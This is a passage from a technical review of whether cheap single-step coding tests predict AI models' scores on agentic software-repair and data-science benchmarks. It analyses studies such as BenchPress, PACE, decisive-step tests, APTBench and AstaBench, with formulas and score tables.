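The solution is g = 1.01 and d = −0.45. P should therefore be 0.8 × 1.01 + 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.99 above average on the agentic test. P's predicted logit is −0.5 + 0.99 = 0.49, or about 62%.

Model Q also scores 85% on the coding test but only 62% on the mathematics contest. The same steps give g = 0.40, d = 0.93 and a predicted agentic score of about 37%. P and Q have the same coding score, but their predicted agentic scores differ by 25 points because their mathematics scores differ.

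The real method looks for the values that best fit all of a model's known scores. It first subtracts the model's average score, so the two factors describe only how the model's scores differ from that average.

When Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's known scores and predicted them from the rest, the median error was 4.6 points. Always guessing the benchmark's average would have given a median error of about 10 points. The predictions put 84% of all pairs of models in the right order, and 92% of pairs whose true scores were at least five points apart. An updated table from August 2026, with 129 models and 253 benchmarks, gave a median error of 4.4 points.

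### How well BenchPress predicts agentic scores

The median error of 4.6 points covers every kind of benchmark, and agentic ones may well be harder to predict than most. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that a wide spread of scores on a benchmark clearly makes the error larger. Agentic benchmarks often have a wide spread, as Terminal-Bench did in the comparison by Yu and colleagues. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also report that SWE-bench Verified correlates strongly with tests of competition mathematics, but the correlations for Terminal-Bench are noisier.

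They also tried predicting each benchmark from the single other benchmark that correlates best with it. ComplexFuncBench, a test of tool use, was one of the five hardest to predict. Its best predictor was another tool-use test, the airline part of τ-bench, but the median error was still 11.4 points.

Predictions improved when many models had scores on the benchmark and when the table included at least one closely correlated benchmark. SWE-bench Verified probably benefits from both, since most developers report it and the table contains several related benchmarks, but a new agentic benchmark with few published scores would not.

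These related benchmarks are a problem for the claim that single-step tests can replace agentic ones, because BenchPress may be predicting one agentic score from another. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that the error did not measurably change when they hid all benchmarks in the same category as the one they were predicting, but this does not rule out the problem. They classify SWE-bench Verified as a coding benchmark and Terminal-Bench 2.0 as an agentic one, so each could still be used to predict the other. The experiment also pools 43 benchmarks from all categories. When they instead hid every benchmark with a correlation of 0.85 or more with the one they were predicting, the errors grew.

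Their search for the most informative small set of tests is better evidence. The best five were GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam (very hard academic questions), MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), ARC-AGI-1 (abstract puzzles) and a model's rating on the programming-contest site Codeforces. None of these is agentic, yet from a model's scores on these five alone, BenchPress reproduced the model's known scores with a median error of 3.9 points. That figure somewhat understates the error, because it counts the five scores BenchPress was given as errors of zero and the researchers chose the five tests using the same data. Only one of the five involves programming. HumanEval and MBPP+, a stricter version of MBPP, are also in the table, but neither is among the first ten choices in any set that Zeng and Papailiopoulos selected for accuracy.

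The second factor gives another reason not to rely on short coding tests alone. It has MBPP+ and BigCodeBench, two tests of short programs, near one end, and tests of agents that search the web, a test of agents that look for security flaws, and mathematics contests near the other. If this factor is real, a model whose MBPP+ score is high for its general level will tend to do slightly worse than expected on those agentic tests. However, Epoch AI's second component has agentic tasks and advanced mathematics at opposite ends, not the same end. Both results come from tables with many estimated scores, so neither reliably shows how agentic skill differs from other skills.

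Individual predictions are also much less certain than the median error suggests. Zeng and Papailiopoulos calculate ranges that should contain the true score 90% of the time, and these are typically 27 points wide. For model P, whose predicted score is 62%, a range that wide would run from about 48% to 75%. Predictions this uncertain are precise enough to tell a strong agent from a weak one, but not to choose between two leading models.

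### Choosing a hundred cheap questions

In *PACE*, Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether short tests can replace agentic benchmarks, because their method uses no agentic scores from the new model. They estimate that a task on SWE-bench Verified costs about $1.19 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, or nearly $600 for all 500 tasks. Most questions on short tests cost a cent or two at most. PACE picks 100 of these questions whose answers together predict the agentic score.

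The questions come from 19 non-agentic benchmarks. Five of these involve code, including HumanEval, MBPP, LiveCodeBench and RepoBench. The others cover planning, tool calls, following instructions, general knowledge, mathematics and images. Song and colleagues had results for 14 recent models on all 19 and on four agentic benchmarks. The four are SWE-bench Verified; SWE-bench Multimodal, whose issues include screenshots; SWT-Bench, where the agent writes tests that expose a reported bug; and GAIA, where it answers questions that require browsing and tools. All agentic scores came from one harness, OpenHands, so differences between harnesses can't have distorted the comparison.

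They used leave-one-out testing, which works as follows:

1. Set aside one of the 14 models.
2. For each question in the pool, calculate how closely the other 13 models' results on it match their order on the agentic benchmark.
3. Pick 100 questions, some by this correlation alone and some by also considering how much they contribute to the main patterns in the whole pool.
4. Fit a formula that turns the results on the 100 questions into an agentic score. To reduce the effect of chance, fit it to many versions of the agentic score, each from a random redraw of the benchmark's tasks.
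5. Predict the score of the model set aside, and compare it with the real one.
6. Repeat with each of the other models set aside in turn.

The results were:

| Agentic benchmark | Average error, points | Rank correlation ρ | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 5.77 | 0.79 | 83.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 2.09 | 0.67 | 78.5% |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 2.23 | 0.89 | 85.4% |
| SWT-Bench | 5.12 | 0.89 | 90.1% |
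| Average | 3.80 | 0.81 | 84.4% |

SWE-bench Verified has the smallest error but also the lowest rank correlation. This can happen when the models' scores are close together, because even a poor method then makes small errors. Song and colleagues also tried Lasso, a standard statistical method that selects the questions and fits the formula in one step. Its average error on SWE-bench Verified was only 2.82 points, but its ρ was 0.15, so it was almost useless for ranking the models. PACE put about one pair of models in five in the wrong order, which is a more useful figure for a buyer than the average error.

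### What the chosen questions test

Song and colleagues count only seven of the 100 questions used to predict SWE-bench Verified scores as code generation. The counts they give for each ability imply that four of these seven come from RepoBench and none from HumanEval or MBPP. If short coding tests were the best predictors of agentic coding, most of the 100 questions should come from them. No task in SWE-bench Verified depends on reading images, yet 34 of the questions come from VisualWebBench, which asks about screenshots of web pages, and 29 come from VisualPuzzles, which tests reasoning about pictures. Song and colleagues count the VisualWebBench questions as information retrieval as well as image understanding.

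Song and colleagues explain that most of the 14 models can already answer the coding questions, so those questions no longer separate better models from worse ones, but the visual questions do. That would also explain why their result differs from that of Ruan and colleagues, who found a large weight for HumanEval when models' scores on it still varied widely.

The visual questions may also predict agent performance simply because some models can't process images. Several of the 14 models, such as DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3 Coder, accept only text. The questions may do little more than separate these from the OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models, which accept images and are mostly stronger agents. If so, the questions would stop being useful predictors once the text-only models were given image input, even if their coding stayed the same.

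Some questions can also correlate with the agentic score by chance. With 13 models, roughly one in a thousand unrelated questions will have a correlation of 0.8 or more, positive or negative. The pool contains tens of thousands of questions, so dozens could correlate this strongly by luck. PACE also accepts negative correlations, so it can select a question because the better agents tend to get it wrong. Leave-one-out testing protects the accuracy figures from lucky questions, since they don't help predict the model set aside. It doesn't make the choice of questions meaningful, and Song and colleagues warn against relying on the weights of individual questions.

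PACE is therefore evidence that tests that are cheap to run can predict agentic coding scores, but not that cheap coding tests are especially good predictors. This is consistent with the near-zero or negative correlations that Yu and colleagues found for HumanEval and MBPP, since a single coding test can fail as a predictor even when a broad mix of tests succeeds.

### Models of different ages

The main objection to this evidence is that models released years apart differ on almost everything. Epoch AI raises this objection about its own figures. One of its benchmarks has scores for models ranging from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Nearly any test would rank the second above the first, so benchmarks that cover many years will correlate strongly even if they measure different things. But a buyer usually chooses among models released within a few months of each other.

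A standard formula shows how large the effect can be. Suppose two benchmarks have a correlation of r over models of all ages, and someone then looks only at a group whose scores on the first benchmark have k times the original spread. If the relation between the benchmarks is a straight line with the same amount of noise everywhere, the correlation in the smaller group is

$$r' = \frac{kr}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + k^2r^2}}$$

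Epoch AI's median correlation of 0.73 would fall to 0.47 if the spread were half as wide, and to 0.26 if it were a quarter as wide. The formula is for Pearson's r, so it gives only a rough estimate for rank correlations.

Correlations based on only a few models cause a similar problem. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found a correlation of 0.99 between GDPval, which covers professional tasks, and WideSearch, a test of web search. Only five models had scores on both, and they warn that this doesn't mean one skill predicts the other. The typical benchmark in their table has a correlation of 0.97 with its closest match. That figure is high partly because the closest match is chosen from up to 132 candidates, some of which share only a handful of models with the benchmark.

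The objection about age applies less to PACE, because its 14 models all came out between mid-2025 and early 2026. Its average ρ of 0.81 shows that prediction can work among models of similar age. But its ρ for SWE-bench Verified is 0.67, and with 14 models, Fisher's formula gives a 95% interval of about 0.22 to 0.89. That result also depends heavily on details of the method. Without the random redraws in step 4, ρ falls to 0.39.

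### New kinds of model

All these methods learn from existing models, so they work best for a new model that resembles them. Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested this by predicting the scores of 27 models, using only models released before each one. The median error was 9.2 points with one known score for the new model and 4.8 points with five. In a separate experiment, they predicted the scores of the newest third of their models, and errors were larger when BenchPress had learned from the oldest third than from the middle third. Errors were also larger for models with no close match in the table.

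Song and colleagues expect the same of PACE and recommend refreshing the set of models regularly. They also note that a developer who knows the 100 questions could train a model on them, which would raise its predicted agentic score without making it a better agent. A developer with no such intent may still break the usual pattern, for example by training a model heavily on agent tasks and little else. That developer would have good reason to want an inexpensive prediction, but would have few similar models to base it on.

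## The view that short tests work if they are cut from agent runs

Some researchers agree that tests like HumanEval predict agent performance poorly, but they attribute this to the tests' content, not their length. They think a short test can predict it if the test uses a decision that a real agent faced. They cut off the record of a successful repair by an agent partway and test a model on the next step. The model's prompt includes the issue, the opened files and the earlier test results from that run.

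These tests are mainly for developers choosing between base checkpoints.

### Running base checkpoints as agents

Running the base checkpoints as agents is a poor alternative to short tests. Yu and colleagues tried six, and five scored 0.0% on SWE-bench Verified, although the post-trained versions of those five score between 38.8% and 80.6%.

Much of the problem is format. A base checkpoint may keep writing the transcript, including the computer's replies, instead of writing one command and waiting for the output. In one of their trials, a checkpoint wrote prose instead of a command 48% of the time, and in more than half of those cases it made up a tool's output or a message from the user.

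A harness designed for base checkpoints gives much better results. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (Qin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents each run as a plain document, with reasoning under a heading and commands between tags. Each run began with three steps from another agent's run, and the model got one hint if it repeated itself or submitted without editing anything. Six base checkpoints solved between 4% and 39% of SWE-bench Verified. On a sample of 100 tasks, two of the checkpoints solved 24% and 28% without the three opening steps. When one of these two had to write everything in JSON, a strict data format, its score fell from 33% to 4%.

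A score of zero in an ordinary harness is therefore weak evidence of how well a base checkpoint can code. But Qin, Huang and colleagues did not test any of the five checkpoints that scored zero, so it is unclear how much those would improve. They also gave four of their models the same light fine-tuning, and the models kept their order on SWE-bench Verified. They treat this as a consistency check, not proof that such runs predict the finished models.

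### Finding the decisive step

Yu and colleagues avoid the format problem by having a finished agent do most of the task. Their method has four steps:

1. A strong post-trained model (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 or Kimi K3) solves a task in a harness, and software records the trajectory.
2. The researchers replay the trajectory in a fresh copy of the environment and run the task's tests on the code as it stood after a given change.
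3. They look for the decisive step, which is the first step after which all the tests pass.
4. They cut the trajectory there. Everything before the decisive step becomes the prompt, and the agent's action at that step becomes the reference answer.

In symbols, the decisive step is

$$T^* = \min\{T \in C : V(P_{\le T}) = 1\}$$

where C is the set of steps that changed code, P with the subscript ≤T is the combined patch after step T, and V is 1 if the verifier accepts that patch and 0 if it doesn't.

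Running the tests is slow, so the researchers don't check every change. They check the last one, then one in the middle, and keep halving the range. This works if the patch keeps passing once it first passes. If the agent broke its own fix and repaired it again, the search could pick a step after the first fix.

In the first section's invented example of repairing the table export, two tests still failed after the first edit. The decisive step is the second edit, which makes an exception for Excel. The prompt would include the issue, the search results, the opened files, the first edit and the two failed tests, so the tested model would only have to write the second edit.

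Yu and colleagues chose this step because it is the only step whose value the tests confirm. Another agent might have searched for a different word or opened the files in a different order and still fixed the bug, so a model that disagrees with the recorded agent about those steps isn't necessarily worse.

### Three tests at the decisive step

The simplest of their three tests measures how probable the model finds the agent's successful action. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, so one can feed it the recorded action and read off the probability of each token in turn. The score is in bits per byte:

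$$\text{BPB} = -\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{j \in S} \log_2 p(t_j \mid t_1, \dots, t_{j-1})$$

S is the set of tokens in the action, and |B| is the action's length in bytes (one byte per ordinary character). A lower score is better. Dividing by bytes lets us compare models that split text into tokens differently. The score leaves out the brackets and labels that a tool call requires, because a base checkpoint may not have learned that format.

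Suppose the decisive edit is the 24-byte line `write_header = not excel`, which a model splits into four tokens. If it gives them probabilities of 1/4, 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4, these correspond to 2, 1, 1 and 2 bits. The total is 6 bits, or 0.25 bits per byte. If another model gives them 1/8, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the total is 9 bits, or 0.375 bits per byte. On one set of real trajectories, Qwen-3.5-35B scored 0.092 bits per byte and Nemotron-Nano scored 0.149. At those rates, a 100-byte action has a probability of about 1 in 600 under Qwen-3.5-35B and 1 in 31,000 under Nemotron-Nano.

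The other two tests use the verifier. In Patch MCQ, a multiple-choice test, the model sees the successful action beside three actions that other models proposed at the same point and that failed the tests. For the table export, the four options might be:

- write the headings unless the Excel export is calling the function (correct)
- remove the headings from Excel files altogether
- undo the first edit
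- write the headings only if the table has rows

Models often favour a particular letter, so each question appears four times with the options moved round by one place. The score of an option o is the average probability of its letter:

$$\bar{p}(o) = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{r=0}^{3} p(\ell_r(o) \mid u_r)$$

Here u_r is the prompt in arrangement r, and ℓ_r is the option's letter in that arrangement. The model gets the question right if the correct option has the highest average. Suppose a model is biased toward the letter A and gives the correct option 0.5 when it is A and 0.3 in each other position, for an average of 0.35. A wrong option gets 0.4 as A and 0.2 elsewhere, for an average of 0.25. In the arrangement where the wrong option is A, the model would have chosen it by 0.4 to 0.3, but the correct option has the higher average across all four arrangements.

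In the last test, prefix-conditioned pass@K, the model writes its own continuation:

$$\text{pass@}K = \frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{i \in I} \mathbf{1}\left[\text{at least one of } K \text{ continuations of prefix } i \text{ passes}\right]$$

I is the set of recorded prefixes, and the bold 1 equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. If a model writes 16 continuations for the table export and two pass, that prefix counts as solved. If all 16 fail on a second prefix, pass@16 across the two prefixes is 50%. Any patch that passes the tests counts, even if it looks nothing like the recorded one.

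The model gets help beyond the recorded steps. The prompt tells it that the investigation is complete and to edit the code now, and the software writes the first few characters of the command. In a trial on eight prefixes, supplying those characters raised the share of usable commands from 27% to 50%. The model may take at most three steps. Most tasks were still hard. With 16 tries, the ten base checkpoints solved between 2.5% and 41.7% of the prefixes from the benchmark DeepSWE.

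### How well the three tests predict

Yu and colleagues applied these tests to the same ten base checkpoints that they had used for HumanEval and the other single-step tests. They cut trajectories from SWE-bench Verified and from DeepSWE, which has original, longer tasks in several programming languages. SWE-bench Multilingual, one of the benchmarks they tried to predict, has repairs in nine languages. The rank correlations (ρ) with the finished models' scores were:

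| Trajectories from | Benchmark to predict | Bits per byte | Patch MCQ | Prefix pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | SWE-bench Verified | 0.964 | 0.867 | 0.951 |
| DeepSWE | SWE-bench Multilingual | 0.976 | 0.927 | 0.945 |
| DeepSWE | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 0.833 | 0.796 | 0.930 |
| SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Verified | 0.915 | 0.903 | 0.906 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | not given | 0.900 | 0.820 |

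These correlations are all much higher than HumanEval's correlation of −0.394 with SWE-bench Verified. Their advantage over RepoBench, the best single-step test, is less certain. Fisher's formula gives a 95% interval of about 0.85 to 0.99 for the 0.964 in the first row, which overlaps with RepoBench's interval of 0.42 to 0.96.

The tests don't need trajectories from the benchmark they are meant to predict. For two of the three tests, trajectories from DeepSWE predicted SWE-bench Verified better than trajectories from SWE-bench Verified itself. This makes it less likely that the tests work only because the checkpoints had seen the SWE-bench repairs during training.

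The number of tries also matters. With SWE-bench Verified trajectories, ρ was 0.988 for 16 tries but 0.906 for 32, because with 32 tries the best checkpoints solved up to 84% of the prefixes and Nemotron-Ultra caught up with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A developer would have to choose the number in advance, without knowing which would work best.

A third source of trajectories was SWE-Pro, a benchmark of longer tasks like those in companies. The reported correlations with SWE-bench Verified are 0.96 for bits per byte, 0.61 for Patch MCQ and 0.83 for prefix pass@32. The last two may be mislabelled, because the Patch MCQ and pass@32 figures for the other two sources in the same table match the correlations the paper gives elsewhere for Terminal-Bench. If 0.61 does refer to SWE-bench Verified, Patch MCQ's correlation with it depends heavily on where the questions come from.

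Using only the decisive step slightly improved the prediction. When Yu and colleagues averaged bits per byte over every step of the DeepSWE trajectories, including all the searching and file reading, ρ with SWE-bench Verified was 0.915. With the decisive step alone, it was 0.964. The change corrected the order of two pairs of checkpoints. One of those pairs, Kimi-K2 and Qwen-3.5-35B, is only 2.1 points apart on SWE-bench Verified. Pearson's r rose only from 0.960 to 0.965.

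The researchers also compared the tests with the results of the three checkpoints to which they had given identical fine-tuning:

| Base checkpoint | SWE-bench Verified after fine-tuning | Bits per byte | Patch MCQ | Prefix pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Nano | 28.5% | 0.149 | 33.4% | 13.1% |
| Nemotron-Super | 53.1% | 0.100 | 34.4% | 34.6% |
| Qwen-3.5-35B | 61.2% | 0.092 | 36.2% | 46.9% |

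All three tests rank the three models correctly with SWE-Pro trajectories. With DeepSWE trajectories, bits per byte and Patch MCQ each rank one pair of models in the wrong order. Three models have only six possible orders, so an unrelated test would get the right one by chance a sixth of the time. Passing this check is therefore only weak evidence that the tests work, though failing it would have been a bad sign.

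### APTBench and its faulty questions

APTBench, which Qin and colleagues published a year earlier, also makes short questions from agent runs. Its software-engineering half has 3,727 questions. Some show the record of a repair up to a certain step and ask for the next plan or command. In one example, the correct plan is to rerun a script to see whether the fault is gone, and the wrong plans come from later in the same run. Others are about finding the faulty lines, choosing between patches or setting up a project's software. The other half covers agents that research questions on the web.

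In the original comparison, APTBench correlated much better with SWE-bench Verified than MMLU or EvalPlus did. Yu and colleagues confirmed that it predicts well on their ten checkpoints, with a ρ of 0.879 for the average software-engineering score. But they also checked 1,682 of its multiple-choice questions with an automated review, which ran code where necessary, and judged 727 (43.2%) invalid because the marked answer was wrong or another option was equally right. One question is about how a dataset was processed, but its marked answer is to reinstall a software library. Another has two identical options, only one of which is marked correct.

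| Type of question | Questions | Invalid | ρ with SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the patch that fixes the fault | 232 | 27.2% | 0.830 |
| Choose the next plan | 243 | 33.3% | 0.806 |
| Choose the test that exposes the fault | 1,060 | 42.5% | 0.316 |
| Choose the remedy for a setup error | 147 | 90.5% | 0.770 |

The reviewers were promoting a rival test, but the two examples are clear mistakes.

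A test can have many invalid questions and still rank models correctly. Suppose one model gets 80% of the valid questions right and another gets 60%, and both get 25% of the invalid ones right by guessing. If 43% of the questions are invalid, the models score about 56% and 45%, so the gap shrinks from 20 points to about 11 but the order stays the same.

That can't be the whole explanation for the questions on setup errors, because only 14 of the 147 are valid. The invalid ones probably carry information about agent ability too. Qin and colleagues had a language model write a list of steps from a popular reply to a real bug report, then made the wrong options by removing, adding or reordering steps. A model could pick the marked answer because only its steps are in a sensible order, even if they don't solve the stated problem. Good agents may well be better at recognising a sensible procedure,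 but the questions are supposed to test a different skill.

Other results also suggest that APTBench predicts for a different reason than its design implies. The web-research half has a ρ of 0.903 with SWE-bench Verified, slightly higher than the software half. One of its parts, which has the model write a short answer in Chinese from a completed web search, reaches 0.988. That is the highest of 19 parts, so luck probably played a role, but it equals the best result of any test at the decisive step. The part that has the model write the exact next command in a real repair has a ρ of only 0.232. In the original study, the correlation with SWE-bench Verified rose when the researchers left out the questions with the longest prompts, which include the plans and commands from real repairs.

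Exact matching is a poor way to mark such commands because many different ones would work. *GUI-Libra* (2026), a study of agents that operate a computer through its screen, explains why agreement with a recorded action can fail to predict success. Several actions may be valid at each step, and an agent working alone reaches situations that are not in the recording. Bits per byte has a milder form of exact matching's weakness because it rewards only one of the possible fixes, while prefix pass@K accepts all of them.

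### What the tests may be measuring

A model's performance on these short tests predicts how well it will do on the whole job after post-training, even though the tests leave out most of what an agent does. The model completes only the last step, after another agent has found the right files, made the first edits and tested the code.

One possible reason is that post-training teaches models to move from searching to editing. Qin, Huang and colleagues found that the base version of MiMo-V2.5 often kept exploring and never edited anything, so 35% of its runs ended without a patch. When it did submit one, the patch was right more often than Qwen-3.5-35B's (63% against 44% on a sample of tasks). After post-training, only 1.6% of MiMo's runs ended without a patch. If post-training reliably has this effect, the remaining differences between models will mostly be in the quality of their edits, which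 is what a test of the decisive step measures. The evidence for this is limited, because Qwen's share of empty patches fell only from 23% to 13%, and the base and post-trained models ran under different conditions.

Another possibility is that the tests measure how much agent-like text a checkpoint was trained on. Qin, Huang and colleagues followed one of their own models through pre-training. Its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 10% to 27% during the stage that first added records of agent runs to the training data. A checkpoint trained on such records would assign higher probability to another agent's commands and would also have a head start in post-training. This would explain why bits per byte works nearly as well on all steps as on the decisive one.

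The tests may also just be good measures of general capability. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs*, got similar results without any agent runs. Their method, RuDE, shows a base model two answers, one that meets every item on a checklist and one that fails some, and counts how often the model prefers the better answer. The answers cover medicine, law, finance, complicated instructions and creative writing. The results had Pearson correlations above 0.90 with the finished models' scores on the same kinds of task. Larger models generally did better, but the method correctly predicted that the smaller Qwen3-4B would overtake Qwen2.5-7B after further training on medical questions.

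*MobileLLM-R2* (2026) likewise uses a weighted mix of ordinary benchmark scores and pass@16 to predict the later tool use of checkpoints from a single training run. The mix's weights came from checkpoints before step 500,000 and also worked for later ones. Comparing checkpoints from one run is easier than comparing models from different companies, but this method didn't require recorded agent runs either.

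The strongest evidence against reading bits per byte as a narrow measure of judgement comes from Yu and colleagues. They used it to answer the DeepSWE multiple-choice questions by scoring each of the four patches separately and picking the most probable. The ten checkpoints were right only 26.9% of the time on average, when guessing would give 25%. The measure ranks the checkpoints almost perfectly but barely separates working patches from failed ones, so it must reflect something broader, such as familiarity with code or with the way agents write. Patch MCQ is a better test of judgement, since the best checkpoint chose correctly on 51% of the same questions when it saw all four options together and could reason first.

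General capability alone doesn't easily explain why HumanEval and MBPP failed on the same ten checkpoints, unless those two tests are unusually poor measures of it. But the rankings of ten such different checkpoints can't show which explanation is right. It would help to measure bits per byte on ordinary code and prose of the same length as the agent runs. If that predicted the finished models equally well, recording agents would be unnecessary. It would also help to train two copies of a model that differ only in whether they see agent runs. Qin, Huang and colleagues came close to this with their own model, but they lengthened its training texts at the same stage, which may also have raised its score.

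## DS-1000 beside agentic data-science benchmarks

The evidence so far comes mostly from software repair. In data science, DS-1000's field, an agent's extra work is mostly finding and understanding the data, as in the March report example. If that work takes abilities that DS-1000 doesn't test, the systems that score highest on DS-1000 may not be the best data analysts.

Even single-step benchmarks don't fully agree with each other. These are scores from 2023 for five early code models, with DS-1000 in completion mode:

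| Model | HumanEval | MBPP | DS-1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder | 18.0% | 35.0% | 5.7% |
| CodeGen-Mono 16B | 29.3% | 35.3% | 11.7% |
| code-cushman-001 | 33.5% | 45.9% | 18.1% |
| StarCoderBase | 30.4% | 49.0% | 23.8% |
| StarCoder | 33.6% | 52.7% | 26.0% |

The five models rank in the same order on MBPP as on DS-1000, and on HumanEval only code-cushman-001 and StarCoderBase swap places. The gaps between models vary more than the order does. CodeGen-Mono is 1.1 points behind StarCoderBase on HumanEval but scores half as high on DS-1000. Two models can be about equally good at writing short functions while one is much better with data-science libraries. So when HumanEval fails to predict results on an agentic benchmark, the cause may be its subject matter rather than its single-step format. Comparing DS-1000 with agentic data-science benchmarks removes much of the difference in subject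 matter.

### Altering DS-1000 for an agent

Qiao, Li and colleagues (2023), in *TaskWeaver*, describe a Microsoft system for building data-analysis agents. To test it on DS-1000, they put every problem into insertion form, where the model fills a gap in existing code. An agent that only fills the gap is working as a chatbot, so they told it to complete the code, run it and then present the finished code. They dropped problems whose code couldn't run, often because it called an undefined function, `load_data()`, which left 816 of the 1,000 problems.

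In one of the altered problems, the agent has to reorder the six rows of a table to match a given list. The prompt includes the code that creates the table and the list, and the agent only has to write the line that defines `result`. It can now see whether its code works, but it still has no files to find. The prompt also includes an instruction to copy the task description word for word. Otherwise, TaskWeaver's planner could leave out a detail when it passes the task to the component that writes code.

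Qiao and colleagues ran two OpenAI models on this version and on two benchmarks designed for data-science agents:

| Model | DS-1000, altered | DSEval | InfiAgent-DABench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

GPT-4 scored higher on all three benchmarks, but this is weak evidence that they agree, because it was the stronger model on nearly every test at the time. Both models scored lower on DS-1000 than on InfiAgent-DABench, which is a more useful result. A typical InfiAgent-DABench task is to calculate the average fare from a named file of passenger data. Opening a file adds little difficulty if the instructions specify the file and the calculation. Qiao and colleagues attribute the lower DS-1000 scores to ambiguous questions and to the difficulty of marking answers that are tables.

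### The same agents on DS-1000 and on research tasks

Direct evidence on whether DS-1000 ranks systems as agentic data science does is thin. Of the studies in this section, only AstaBench has scores on both for more than two models. Bragg and colleagues ran nine models in a harness called ReAct, in which the model calls tools one step at a time. They also ran eight of the nine in Smolagents Coder, where the model acts by writing Python. That makes 17 agents with scores on DS-1000 and on these harder tasks:

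- DiscoveryBench gives the agent a goal and a collection of datasets, with descriptions, from fields such as sociology and engineering. The agent has to find a relationship in the data and state it. A language model judges whether the answer has the right context, variables and relationship, and the score is the product of the three judgements.
- CORE-Bench-Hard provides the code and data behind a published paper. The agent has to rerun particular analyses and report the results.
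- SUPER-Expert points the agent to a poorly documented research repository. It has to install the software, run a machine-learning experiment and report the outcome.
- The end-to-end research tasks give a question and a detailed description of how to investigate it. The agent writes and runs the code and produces a report, which a language model marks against a checklist.

Since the agents could run code on DS-1000 too, the comparison doesn't show what running code adds, only what changes when an agent has to inspect unfamiliar material and carry out a longer piece of work. The scores, in per cent, were:

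| Model | Harness | DS-1000 | DiscoveryBench | CORE-Bench-Hard | SUPER-Expert | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | ReAct | 78.0 | 30.5 | 45.9 | 41.1 | 36.1 |
| GPT-5 | Smolagents | 75.7 | 26.7 | 13.5 | 3.6 | 46.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | ReAct | 75.6 | 23.2 | 40.5 | 22.6 | 45.7 |
| o3 | ReAct | 74.9 | 33.7 | 56.8 | 16.3 | 28.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Smolagents | 74.7 | 28.8 | 32.4 | 11.7 | 41.5 |
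| GPT-5-mini | ReAct | 71.0 | 26.9 | 45.9 | 34.6 | 12.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | ReAct | 67.0 | 30.5 | 18.9 | 11.2 | 17.1 |
| GPT-5-mini | Smolagents | 65.2 | 27.7 | 5.4 | 14.2 | 22.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | ReAct | 55.4 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 20.0 | 0.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | ReAct | 54.1 | 24.3 | 0.0 | 13.1 | 4.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | Smolagents | 48.0 | 28.4 | 21.6 | 7.0 | 33.3 |
| GPT-4o | ReAct | 43.7 | 13.2 | 5.4 | 5.9 | 1.5 |
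| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Smolagents | 28.9 | 24.7 | 13.5 | 7.5 | 28.6 |
| GPT-4o | Smolagents | 16.8 | 17.8 | 5.4 | 3.9 | 5.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Smolagents | 9.9 | 16.5 | 0.0 | 16.8 | 4.5 |
| Llama 4 Scout | ReAct | 9.7 | 5.9 | 0.0 | 4.7 | 1.4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Smolagents | 2.7 | 20.2 | 0.0 | 8.1 | 0.5 |

These models date from 2024 and 2025 and all have successors, so the table is useful for comparing the tests, not for choosing a model today. The scores give the following rank correlations (ρ) with DS-1000:

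| Agentic benchmark | All 17 agents | 9 ReAct agents | 8 Smolagents agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench-Hard | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Research | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| DiscoveryBench | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| SUPER-Expert | 0.45 | 0.85 | −0.29 |

DS-1000 scores therefore help predict which agents do well on longer work. Across all 17 agents, Fisher's formula gives a 95% interval for the correlation of about 0.47 to 0.92 on CORE-Bench-Hard and 0.24 to 0.86 on DiscoveryBench. For SUPER-Expert the interval is −0.04 to 0.77, which includes zero. The uncertainty is greater than these intervals show, because eight of the models appear twice and the agentic benchmarks are small. SUPER-Expert has 45 tasks and CORE-Bench-Hard has 37, so a single agent's score can easily be off by ten points or more.

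The low correlation for SUPER-Expert comes largely from one agent, GPT-5 in Smolagents. GPT-5 had the highest SUPER-Expert score of the 17 agents when run with ReAct and the lowest when run with Smolagents, although its two DS-1000 scores differ by only 2.3 points. Excluding the Smolagents version raises ρ from 0.45 to 0.69. Bragg and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have tuned GPT-5 for workflows like ReAct's, leaving it less able to adapt to others. Such a weakness hardly shows in DS-1000 scores, perhaps because the problems take so few steps.

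For other models, the harness mattered even on DS-1000. Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 54.1% in ReAct and 9.9% in Smolagents, though its knowledge of Pandas was the same in both. Llama 4 Scout in ReAct cost 11 cents per DS-1000 problem, five times as much as GPT-5, even though its tokens are far cheaper. Bragg and colleagues observe that weak models often take extra steps or get stuck in loops. AstaBench's DS-1000 scores therefore partly measure how well a model operates a harness, a skill the agentic tasks also require. A version of DS-1000 with one prompt and one answer might predict performance on those tasks less well.

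### Which agents DS-1000 can tell apart

Much of the correlation comes from the weak agents. The top five on DS-1000 all score between 74.7% and 78.0%, each with a 95% margin of error of nearly three points. Their scores range from 13.5% to 56.8% on CORE-Bench-Hard, from 3.6% to 41.1% on SUPER-Expert and from 28.0% to 46.5% on the research tasks. Among these five, DS-1000's ρ with the four agentic benchmarks lies between −0.1 and 0.4. Five agents are too few to estimate a correlation, but someone choosing between them would have learned very little from DS-1000.

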